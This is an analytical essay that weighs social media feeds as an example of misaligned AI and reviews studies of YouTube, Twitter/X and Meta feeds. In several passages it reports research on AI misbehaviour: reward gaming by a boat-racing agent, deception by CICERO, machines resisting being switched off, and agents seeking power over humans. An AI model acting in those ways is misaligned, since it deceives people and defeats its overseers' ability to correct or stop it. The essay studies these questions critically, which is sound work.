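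A review for the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, objected to the idea that the machine is irresistible. The reviewer had deleted Facebook years earlier and turned off most notifications, and asked what the supercomputer was going to do about that (AIER). This is a good reply to "checkmate", but a weaker one to Raskin, who says in the film that feeds tilt the floor, so that anyone can still walk uphill but fewer people will. A small tilt could matter across a population even if everyone could resist it. Raskin's image is the most defensible account of influence in the film, more so than the voodoo doll or the supercomputer that always wins.

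Maria Farrell, an Irish writer on technology policy, had criticised this kind of storyteller before most people could see the film. *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (Farrell, 2020) describes executives who suddenly see their old employers as toxic and reinvent themselves as experts on taming them. She thought these men generally meant well, but asked why they got so much of the attention and money. The essay began to circulate again that September, and Farrell explained that the executives' redemption story leaves out the low point. In the Bible, the prodigal son hits rock bottom in a pigsty and decides to beg for work as a servant before his father forgives him. BoffoSocko's *Read The Prodigal Techbro (The Conversationalist)* (2020) quotes a passage complaining that exhausted activists who never took the companies' money get a fraction of the attention.

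Harris doesn't fully fit the pattern, since he raised his objections while still at Google. But Farrell's criticism bears on the recommender example, because a story about a runaway machine is convenient for the people who built it. Seibert says in the film that nobody ever intended these consequences. The film also includes a clip of Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, saying that he, Zuckerberg and others understood they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology and "did it anyway". If Parker is right, the software was doing roughly what its makers wanted, so it was not misaligned, at least not with the company.

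### Is a feed an existential risk?

The film reached people who already worried about AI, and they were divided. That September, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, began an online discussion of whether Harris was right to call feeds an existential threat. They used Bostrom's strict definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. One participant thought many of the effects in the film were terrible but did not come close to meeting this definition, unless mass surveillance led to a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Another pointed to research suggesting that people had exaggerated the dangers of fake news and filter bubbles.

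The most forceful defence of Harris was that anyone afraid of a paperclip maximiser should be afraid of the most sophisticated maximisers that exist, which in 2020 were recommender systems. Companies had spent far more on them than on GPT-3, then the leading language model. Someone replied that a general AI could by definition do everything a recommender system can do and much more, so an argument about the danger of one doesn't apply to the other. That seems right, because the paperclip story depends on the machine's enormous range of abilities. Being a maximiser isn't enough to make something dangerous, since a thermostat has a goal too.

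A more promising suggestion was that feeds are a risk factor, because they could distract people from a pandemic or a war until it was too late, even if they destroyed nothing themselves. This is close to what Harris says in the film. Another participant listed features that might let a feed become dangerous before anyone noticed. Few companies can build a feed on this scale, it can show any post to any of three billion people, its owner has reason to optimise over a long horizon, and early failures would be hard to detect. The long horizon is doubtful, because the ranking system YouTube described in 2024 learned from only a few days of behaviour.

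Robert Wiblin raised similar doubts with Harris that December on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. Wiblin sympathized with the film's conclusions but was not convinced by its arguments. He pointed out that newspapers had sold sensational stories for centuries, that people had always mixed with those who shared their politics, and that conspiracy theorists would have found one another on ordinary websites if Facebook had never existed. He suggested that it was fairer to compare the world with Facebook to that alternative than to a world in which everybody reads Wikipedia.

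Harris's best answer pointed to a real effect of Facebook's software, which found members for groups automatically. By contrast, anyone who set up a website for a strange idea had to get people to visit it. He gave the example of DiResta, who joined a group about making baby food and found Facebook recommending groups opposed to vaccines. He was less convincing when he cited a DeepMind paper on "degenerate feedback loops" as an admission that YouTube's recommendations reinforce themselves, because the paper is a mathematical analysis with simulations and has the same limits as other work on simulated users.

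He also made two concessions that viewers of the film might not expect. One was that advertising is "not that persuasive overall", which counts against Lanier's claim that advertisers are buying changed behaviour. The other was that, over the previous two years, YouTube and Facebook had greatly reduced the effects he complained about. YouTube had cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories and similar videos by roughly 70 to 80 per cent, and Harris asked why it would have done that if there had been no problem. That's a fair question, and his critics should answer it. But the cut also shows that a company could change its recommender system when it wanted to, as LeCun had told Russell.

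Asked what the main danger was, Harris told Wiblin that "the machines profit by making human beings more and more predictable", which is almost exactly Russell's claim. But his explanation was that companies were collecting more data and building better models of each user, and a model can improve without the person changing. Harris later said that people were falling into simpler habits, and mentioned the cruder grammar of online comments, but he offered no evidence that software had learned to cause this because it was profitable.

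### First contact

In January 2023, about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, people inside AI companies called Harris and Raskin to ask for help, Harris says in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). The calls led the Center to shift its main effort from social media to AI. On 9 March, Harris and Raskin gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma* to technologists and officials at a private gathering in San Francisco.

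In the transcript from The Singju Post, they call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, in the form of "curation AI", which chooses among things people have made. They describe language models and image generators as the second contact, with "creation AI". Harris says that "humanity lost" in the first contact, when a fairly simple technology was enough to cause addiction, polarisation, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. He says nobody has fixed the misalignment problem with social media, because it has become too entangled with everything else.

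In 2020 Harris used the fear of AI to make people take feeds seriously, and the film's hour and a half was meant to show that feeds do harm. By 2023 he was listing those harms in one sentence as a reason to take AI seriously. This new argument depended on his audience already accepting the film's most disputed conclusion, that feeds do harm.

Harris and Raskin drew mainly a lesson about companies from social media. A technology that confers power starts a race, they argued, and if nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy. They told the audience that they had not come to talk about an AI that improves itself and kills everyone, although they considered that a real concern. Their argument about races would hold even if feeds could not change anyone's preferences. It is also closer to Stross's view of corporations than to Russell's view of algorithms.

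Later versions focused on the software again. In a November 2025 interview, Harris described the software behind social media as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue" and a "very simple baby AI" (The Singju Post (2025)). "Rogue" is hard to justify for software whose weights employees edit. "Baby" is a cleverer word because it implies that feeds and chatbots are earlier and later stages of the same technology. Both learn from data to make predictions, but ChatGPT didn't develop out of Facebook's ranking formula, and a larger feed would still only rank posts.

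The phrase spread to a second film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Kwan, who shared an Oscar for directing *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, produced it after being impressed by *The Social Dilemma* and by Harris. In Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, Kwan calls social media "sort of like the baby AI" and says that this first contact led him to the subject. He seems to have avoided one of the earlier film's faults, since Harris and Raskin appear alongside enthusiasts for AI and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The director asks both sides whether it is a good time to have a child.

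Tristan Harris told the podcaster Sam Harris that April that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened", but added that he had known only the general direction (The Singju Post (2026)). He also said that at an effective altruism conference in about 2015, he had been frustrated that people were obsessed with a hypothetical danger from AI when social media was already a real runaway AI. He now thinks he was "really wrong" not to take their worry seriously.

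## What is the example used to show in arguments about AI risk?

In January 2020, three months after *Human Compatible* came out, Quanta Magazine published an article on Russell's work that opens with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. The writer concedes that people can dismiss the story as academic, then answers them by saying that misaligned AI "has become an issue far sooner than expected" and giving YouTube's feed as the example.

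Most of the article's evidence is Tufekci's account of what YouTube offered her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, says that many engineers have made mistakes about the incentives they give their systems. Near the end, the writer makes the preference-change claim in passing, saying that YouTube's algorithm amplified people's worst impulses and so made them easier to satisfy, but gives no evidence for it.

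### How the wording changed

Reference works soon took up the example, but without some of its qualifications. In August 2021 a research centre at Stanford published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Its example of a badly chosen goal is "some recommender systems", which "may optimize simple engagement metrics" instead of well-being. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), published the following month, states more definitely that some platforms maximised click-through rates and "unintentionally addicted many users". That sentence has no citation, although an earlier passage on clicks and viewing time cites a study linking Facebook use to lower well-being in young adults.

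A popular online encyclopaedia's article on AI alignment draws on both. It changes "many users" to addiction on a global scale, and it quotes the Stanford phrase about engagement metrics without "some" or "may", which presents a guarded remark as a finding about social media in general.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use feeds as their first AI example of "proxy gaming" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They write, somewhat cautiously, that feeds often select enraging and addictive content, and that people "sometimes" develop extreme beliefs as a result. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of public opinion, reproduces a condensed version of the overview that still uses YouTube and Facebook to illustrate proxy gaming.

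The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the example to general readers in *Nexus* (2024). *The Alignment Problem* (2026), a blogger's summary, says he introduces it with Napoleon and George W. Bush, who won military victories that didn't serve their countries' long-term aims. Harari thinks maximising engagement is shortsighted in the same way. His main case is Myanmar. In a passage reprinted in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, he contrasts monks who preached hatred with an abbot who sheltered Muslims from a mob, and says that the algorithms "were the kingmakers" between them. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review, states as fact that companies engineer feeds for engagement, so angry nonsense crowds out reasonable discussion.

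These writers use the same story for different purposes, and the purposes need different claims to be true.

| Use of the example | What it is supposed to show | Which claims it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | A system can reach its measured goal and still fail people | Proxy claim |
| Proof of damage | A simple system with a slightly wrong goal can hurt a great many people | Proxy and harm claims |
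| Precedent | Society reacts too late to a dangerous technology | Harm claim |
| Testbed | Researchers can practise on feeds before they have to align more capable AI | Only some gap, however small, between what feeds do and what users value |

None of these uses needs the preference-change claim, which is the most distinctive part of Russell's version.

### Illustrating a proxy objective

The example works best as an illustration. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call content recommendation "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of the gap between what people can specify and what they want. They then build a simplified feed whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's overall satisfaction is the sum of the four. Because attention and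 screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100:

$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that the feed starts out chronological, with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. With invented starting figures, and with no amount allowed to fall below zero, optimisation could go like this:

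| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Measured goal | Designer's real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured goal rises throughout. The real total also rises at first, because the chronological feed left room to improve revenue and engagement, but then it drops below its starting point. A company that checked its new feed partway through would find that everything had improved and have no reason to expect the later loss.

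The loss in the table is modest because nothing in it can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the system fully optimizes an incomplete goal. This requires that the omitted things can fall far enough, and that gains in one thing cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

They also show that a designer who revises the goal at regular intervals, after checking how the system is using its resources, can end up better off even if the system behaves as badly as the rules allow. Facebook did something like this when it stopped ranking by clicks, so the theory partly supports LeCun's side of his argument with Russell. But the designer has to notice that well-being is falling, and well-being is the hardest of the four to measure. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) adds that companies tend to fix problems one at a time, often after the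 problems have become widespread, and that they fix the ones their own staff can see.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer wants the community to do well. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter*, a policy brief from 2022, when Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter, doesn't assume that the company wants this. The brief distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, in which its conduct is good for society. Twitter's feed seemed to be directly aligned, since it was very good at keeping people engaged. The brief compares the harm to pollution. A factory that pollutes a river is still under its owner's control, and the usual remedy is to make the owner pay or to change the law. On this view, a feed illustrates a proxy that fails the public but fails the company only in episodes such as clickbait.

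*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) likewise describes feeds as working as designed while diverging from what people value. It also gives predictability a more convincing role than Russell does. People's quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than their considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about reactions. People don't have to become more predictable for this to happen, because the feed serves reactions that were already predictable.

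Even as an illustration, the example has a weakness, because nobody can measure how far a feed falls short of what users value. The shortfall is easier to measure in Hendrycks and colleagues' next example, hospital software that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software selected fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. Researchers could establish this by comparing the software's scores with how sick the patients were. For feeds, the closest equivalents are user surveys and simulations. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) reports that, in a simulated toy society, recommenders that maximised engagement generally led to worse outcomes than aligned ones, "but not always".

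### Proving that a simple system can do wide damage

In the Quanta article, YouTube has to be more than an illustration, because a reader who dismisses the paperclip example could also dismiss misleading thumbnails. The article's answer to the sceptic works only if the feed has done serious damage, and if that damage came from the pursuit of engagement and not mainly from the people who post. The second condition is hard to establish in cases such as Myanmar.

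Even if feeds caused all the harm they are blamed for, it wouldn't follow that a more capable AI would do worse, because the scale of the damage depends heavily on the number of users. If a feed turned one user in 10,000 into an extremist, it would produce 200,000 extremists among two billion users, but only five on a site with 50,000. A crude system with many users could therefore do more harm than a capable one with few, so the argument needs a reason to think that capability itself increases harm.

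Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a more intelligent system is better at finding ways to score well without doing what people wanted, and that giving it more power to act gives it more means of doing so. This is plausible. In their example, a boat-racing program learned that it could collect more points by circling three targets, crashing and catching fire than by finishing the race. But capability can also help make a proxy match its purpose more closely. Facebook needed a better model to recognise the posts that users called "bad for the world", and the obstacle was its unwillingness to accept fewer visits.

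*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* adds the premise that a single flaw could appear in many products at once, because developers can build them all on one model. It also describes a scenario in which institutions use such models to maximise profit or GDP and cause environmental or geopolitical harm. Feeds are a reasonable small-scale comparison for that scenario, because in both cases an institution chooses a crude target and pursues it efficiently. They are a poorer comparison for an AI that nobody can correct.

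### A precedent for reacting too late

Hendrycks and colleagues mention feeds a second time in their overview, in a list of products whose dangers took years to come to light. The list includes lead, asbestos, tobacco, thalidomide and the radium that factory workers put in their mouths. It ends with social media, which researchers have linked to depression and anxiety among young people. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that companies should test new technology carefully and release it slowly. The Center for Humane Technology draws a similar lesson when it calls feeds humanity's "first contact" with AI.

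This use depends entirely on the claim that feeds caused harm. It doesn't need the proxy claim, since asbestos had no objective at all. If feeds turn out to have done little damage overall, they would instead be a precedent for people panicking about new media before the evidence is in. Saying that feeds are "linked to" harm is also a much weaker claim than saying that thalidomide causes birth defects.

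Another problem is that the list contains only dangers that people missed. One could also list technologies that people feared but that proved fairly safe, and would need both lists to judge how often society reacts too late.

Social media also differs from the other examples in how the warnings came. Pariser and Harris had both raised the alarm by 2013. If society responded slowly, it was because people disagreed about the evidence and companies had money at stake, not because the danger was hidden. That arguably makes feeds a closer precedent for AI than asbestos, because people have warned about AI for decades and others have disputed the warnings.

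But companies could still change their feeds when they acted late, as YouTube did with conspiracy theories. The fear about advanced AI is that acting late may not work, and an example where people could still correct the system can't support that part of the argument.

### A testbed for alignment research

Vendrov and Nixon proposed a more practical use for the example in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019). They argued that improving feeds was one of the best things effective altruists could work on, mainly because the lessons would carry over to AGI (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can). They call a recommender system aligned when it serves what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. In one of their examples, users tell the feed in ordinary language that they want to get fitter or see more of their friends, and the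 feed shifts its suggestions a little. In another, the system sends users a monthly summary of how they have spent their time and asks how they would like to spend it.

They thought that anyone building such a system would run into smaller versions of several problems with AGI:

- Skilled opponents will try to fool it. Intelligence agencies and marketers already attack feeds constantly, with more resources than any company's own testers have.
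- It must work out what people value from what they say, since clicks reveal too little.
- Careful human judgements are expensive, so it must learn a lot from a few of them.
- It should explain its choices and ask people what they want when this is unclear.
- Its designers need to understand how real people and institutions make mistakes.

Feeds also have billions of users, so researchers would quickly find out which ideas worked. They would deal with real human goals, whereas much alignment research at the time used simple simulated worlds.

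Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the alignment problem for AGI, but said they could imagine the true figure being 0.1 or 90 per cent. 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AGI alignment, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent. Vendrov and Nixon took 1 to 10 per cent of that reduction, which put the benefit of aligning recommender systems at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. It isn't obvious why these two numbers should be multiplied, because solving a tenth of the problem is not the same as funding a tenth of a doubling in effort.

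80,000 Hours valued the whole problem at 3 billion years of healthy life per calendar year, so the benefit to AGI alignment comes to between 300,000 and 3 million healthy years. Vendrov and Nixon estimated the direct harm from badly aligned feeds at 1 million, assuming that people spend a combined 100 million years on feeds each year and that a better feed would improve that time by 1 per cent. On these figures, the benefit to AGI alignment might be no larger than the benefit of making feeds nicer to use, although Vendrov and Nixon score AGI higher in their own table. Vendrov admits to "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

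They thought the most serious objection was that companies would align feeds anyway once somebody had shown that it was practical and profitable. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make this happen three years sooner.

Vendrov and Nixon also warned that improving feeds could be dangerous. If people came to see their feeds as sympathetic and trustworthy, they might become less suspicious of AI and hand over more decisions to it. The methods that worked on feeds might then fail on systems above some level of ability, leaving the world worse off than if nobody had improved feeds. Any testbed has a similar limit. Success on feeds, for example, doesn't establish that a method would work on an AI that understood the test and had reasons to pass it. Vendrov and Nixon's smaller worries were that a feed able to reduce anger could also be used to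 increase it, and that it may suppress anger when people ought to be angry, as after the failures over Hurricane Katrina.

The original post blamed feeds for addiction and political radicalisation. In October 2021, after the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the evidence, the authors added a note calling the evidence "quite weak and speculative" and saying that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. They were right about the argument, because a feed that wastes ten minutes of someone's evening still leaves researchers a gap to work on between what the feed does and what the user wants, even if it has never radicalised anybody.

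A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender system raised the more awkward problem of how to measure alignment at all. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, the commenter couldn't tell what to conclude about their true preferences. A testbed needs a way to score results, and for feeds, working out how to score them is a large part of the research.

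Simulated feeds avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides what the users want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues to test a training method that removes a recommender's incentive to control its users' preferences. The experiment showed that removing the incentive "is not enough to ensure safety". This is because every recommender in the simulation changes its readers, whether or not it has an incentive to. The result is useful to alignment researchers even if no real feed has learned to manipulate anyone.

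*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends language models as an alternative testbed to feeds, and as a possible "precursor for aligning more advanced models". Language models already respond to ordinary language, an ability Vendrov and Nixon hoped to add to feeds.

### Planning, switches and power

A feed with the wrong objective is not by itself a reason to think an AI would plan against people, resist being switched off or seek power. Writers who expect AI to do these things usually give separate arguments.

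In the Quanta article, the argument comes from Russell. A machine with a fixed goal can't achieve it while switched off, so a capable one has a reason to protect itself. Russell and his colleagues studied this with a game in which a robot, Robbie, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. If all values in that range are equally likely, booking it is worth +10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet and let her switch it off if she objects. There is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the room, and its average value to her is then +30, so asking is worth

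$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18$$

Robbie does better by letting Harriet decide whether to switch it off. But if Robbie were certain that the room was worth +10 to her, letting her decide would gain nothing, and any chance of her switching Robbie off by mistake would count as a loss. Russell uses this to argue for building machines that are uncertain about what people want. A ranking formula has no such choice to make, because it can only put one post above another.

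Hendrycks and colleagues write that an AI with an unintended goal "would not necessarily be a problem" as long as people had enough power to stop it. They therefore add three premises, which they call plausible but not certain: people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents; perfectly controlled agents will probably be harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which companies may deploy anyway; and some of those agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

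Feeds give some support to the second premise, since Facebook knowingly chose the weaker version of its "bad for the world" model. They give none to the third, and the overview uses other evidence for it, including simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to build shelters without being rewarded for it, and CICERO, a program that learned to mislead its allies in the board game Diplomacy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also states the extra premise explicitly, saying that most technologies are simply tools but future systems "may be more agent-like".

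Harari, by contrast, describes the feed itself as an agent. He writes that in Myanmar, Facebook's algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories". SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* quotes him as saying that power is now "shifting away from humans and toward something else", and illustrates this with Myanmar. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels about the book, Harari calls AI "not a tool, but an alien agent".

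The claim that Facebook's software made a decision is partly right. Nobody at Facebook picked each post that people in Myanmar saw, so the company had left that choice to software. But the software could have put cooking classes first only if users had been more likely to engage with them, or if Facebook had weighted its predictions differently. Calling the ranking a decision makes the feed sound like an early scheming machine. The only people known to have had plans in Myanmar were the soldiers and preachers who used it.

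## Do studies of real feeds bear out the harms it cites?

Writers who use the recommender example as proof of damage make three claims that researchers can test on real feeds: that feeds push people towards political extremes, that ranking by engagement gives users something worse than they would choose for themselves, and that the political damage is large. Much of the early research was about YouTube, because Tufekci had claimed that its recommendations kept getting a little more extreme than whatever people had just watched.

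### The dispute over YouTube

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, seemed to support her. It compared the alt-right, a loose movement of white supremacists, with two milder communities of podcasters and nationalists. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) summarise its findings in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Among nearly six million commenters, those who commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right channels later. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder ones, though not directly to viewers of mainstream media.

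That December, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) came to the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Extremism*, arguing that YouTube "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist videos. They sorted 816 political channels into categories, ran a program that recorded YouTube's recommendations every day, and found that the recommendations favoured mainstream media and cable news. They also distrusted the evidence from comments because so few viewers leave any. For example, the most popular video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views and about 10,000 comments.

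Narayanan, who had spent a year studying radicalisation on YouTube with his students, objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev hadn't analysed real users (Tubefilter, 2019). Their program collected recommendations without logging in and had no viewing history, so it couldn't test Tufekci's charge about how YouTube responds to what a person has watched. They had mentioned this limitation in their paper but thought it unlikely that YouTube treated anonymous visitors very differently.

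Ledwich replied that much of the research on the other side used anonymous data too, according to Columbia Journalism Review. This was fair, since Chaslot's program had no viewing history and Ribeiro's team had left personalisation out of its simulations. When Ribeiro presented the work early in 2020, he agreed that it was "very hard" to claim that YouTube or its recommender system was responsible for the radicalisation, Tubefilter (2020) reports. Neither study had observed what YouTube recommended to real people. In 2019 YouTube had also begun to recommend fewer conspiracy theories and other "borderline" videos, so a study that found no rabbit hole at the end of that year couldn't rule out an earlier one.

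### Watching the viewers

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) got much closer to an answer in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*. Brendan Nyhan is the political scientist who had doubted Chollet's warnings about Facebook. The team recruited 1,181 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The study ran from July to December 2020, and people took part for a median of 133 days.

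The study used other researchers' lists to label channels as "extremist", such as those of white supremacists, or "alternative", a broader group that included Joe Rogan's podcast. About 15 per cent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 per cent watched one from an extremist channel. Only 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels.

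Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel is of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer doesn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
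| The viewer doesn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came after the viewer had been on another website, such as a social network or search engine. Most of the audience's other behaviour also suggested that they were seeking these videos out. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of views of extremist videos. The hostility to women that participants reported in a 2018 survey strongly predicted how much they watched in 2020. Chen and colleagues' model predicts under a minute of alternative videos a week for people at the bottom of the hostility scale and more than six hours for people at the top.

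This is strong evidence that in late 2020 YouTube was not leading large numbers of unsuspecting viewers to extremists, but weaker evidence about how the subscribers found those channels. If YouTube had introduced someone to an extremist channel in 2017 and they had then subscribed, the study would count them as a willing viewer. Even the 2018 survey may have come too late to show what such people believed before they started watching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may already have radicalised the people most open to it before the company changed its system. Also, 3 per cent of American adults is more than seven million people, although many may have watched a single video and closed it.

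Researchers who tested the recommendations directly found more cause for concern. The Markup describes a New York University study which found that YouTube didn't lead most users into extremist rabbit holes but did push them into increasingly narrow ideological ranges. Another team used automated accounts that imitated people with different politics. For far-right accounts, the chance of a far-right recommendation rose by 37 per cent as they went on watching, and the videos became more extreme, according to Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* also took personalisation into account. It tested YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that YouTube promoted extreme content.

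These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues'. Automated accounts accept whatever they are programmed to accept, whereas most people ignore a white supremacist's video when it is offered to them. The effect was also strongest for automated accounts that started on the far right, while Tufekci's description included people who started with ordinary videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers should study the people who make extreme videos as well as the people who want them, because the platform rewards both.

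Liu and colleagues then tested whether slanted recommendations change what people think. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 people in all. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people got recommendations split evenly between the two sides, while others got three that agreed with the video they'd just watched and one that didn't. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect by showing some people a series of increasingly extreme videos and others a series that stayed at one level.

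The slanted recommendations changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their opinions. But the sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and people who fear radicalisation by YouTube think it takes longer than that. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects over a longer period or on a small number of vulnerable people.

### Do users want what engagement ranking selects?

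For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all of their tweets in random order. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the study, had also worked on the simulated feed with tastes arranged around a circle, and Russell's research centre paid for the study.

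Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking raised both the partisanship of tweets and their hostility to the reader's political opponents by 0.24 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size moves a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The ranking raised the anger that authors expressed by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. Readers also said that the selected tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

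Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets that Twitter selected less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its formulas on whether people came back. The ranking made them a little happier but also angrier.

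Milli and colleagues then made a third list from the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that gave people what they say they want would therefore satisfy them better but might still leave them with a one-sided view of politics. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from Twitter's own ranking. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

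In August 2026 a team led from Stanford published a study of how the mismatch arises, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The team surveyed 715 X users about their values, using a standard list of 19 including humility and hedonism, and compared each user's For You feed, which X's software selects, with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to get into the For You feed than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

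Replies seem to be the cause. People often reply to posts that annoy them, and the software treats the reply as a sign of interest. 404 Media reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of users' interactions but seemed to have far more influence than their share suggests. This fits the weights X released the same month, in which a reply counts ten times as much as a like. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers say the content X promotes is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to.

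This illustrates a proxy objective better than clickbait does, because the same action can mean that a user wants more of something or is sick of it. But it doesn't quite establish that users are worse off. A person who values tolerance may want to see intolerant posts in order to argue with them, and a survey of general values can't detect that. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to showing what people would choose. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants set how much weight a feed should give to different values, and the resulting feeds were very different from those ranked by engagement. Participants might not still prefer those feeds after a month, given what the Netflix engineer wrote about uplifting documentaries.

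### Do feeds change political attitudes?

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, when Meta let academics change what consenting users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and ideologically mixed sources. On both platforms they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking was holding back some untrustworthy material at that time.

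None of this detectably changed their attitudes. The main measure was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The experiment was large enough to detect an average change of about 0.03 standard deviations.

A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a group drawn from about 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Scimex's summary says this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. Such content made up only 2.6 per cent of an average feed, so the cut would bring it to about 1.8 per cent. People ended up knowing less about the news, and their politics stayed the same. Another experiment tested Pariser's filter bubble about as directly as anyone has, by showing people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. The Niskanen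 Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that this didn't change attitudes either.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues got a different result by targeting a particular kind of post. Without X's help, they used a browser extension to rearrange participants' feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three.

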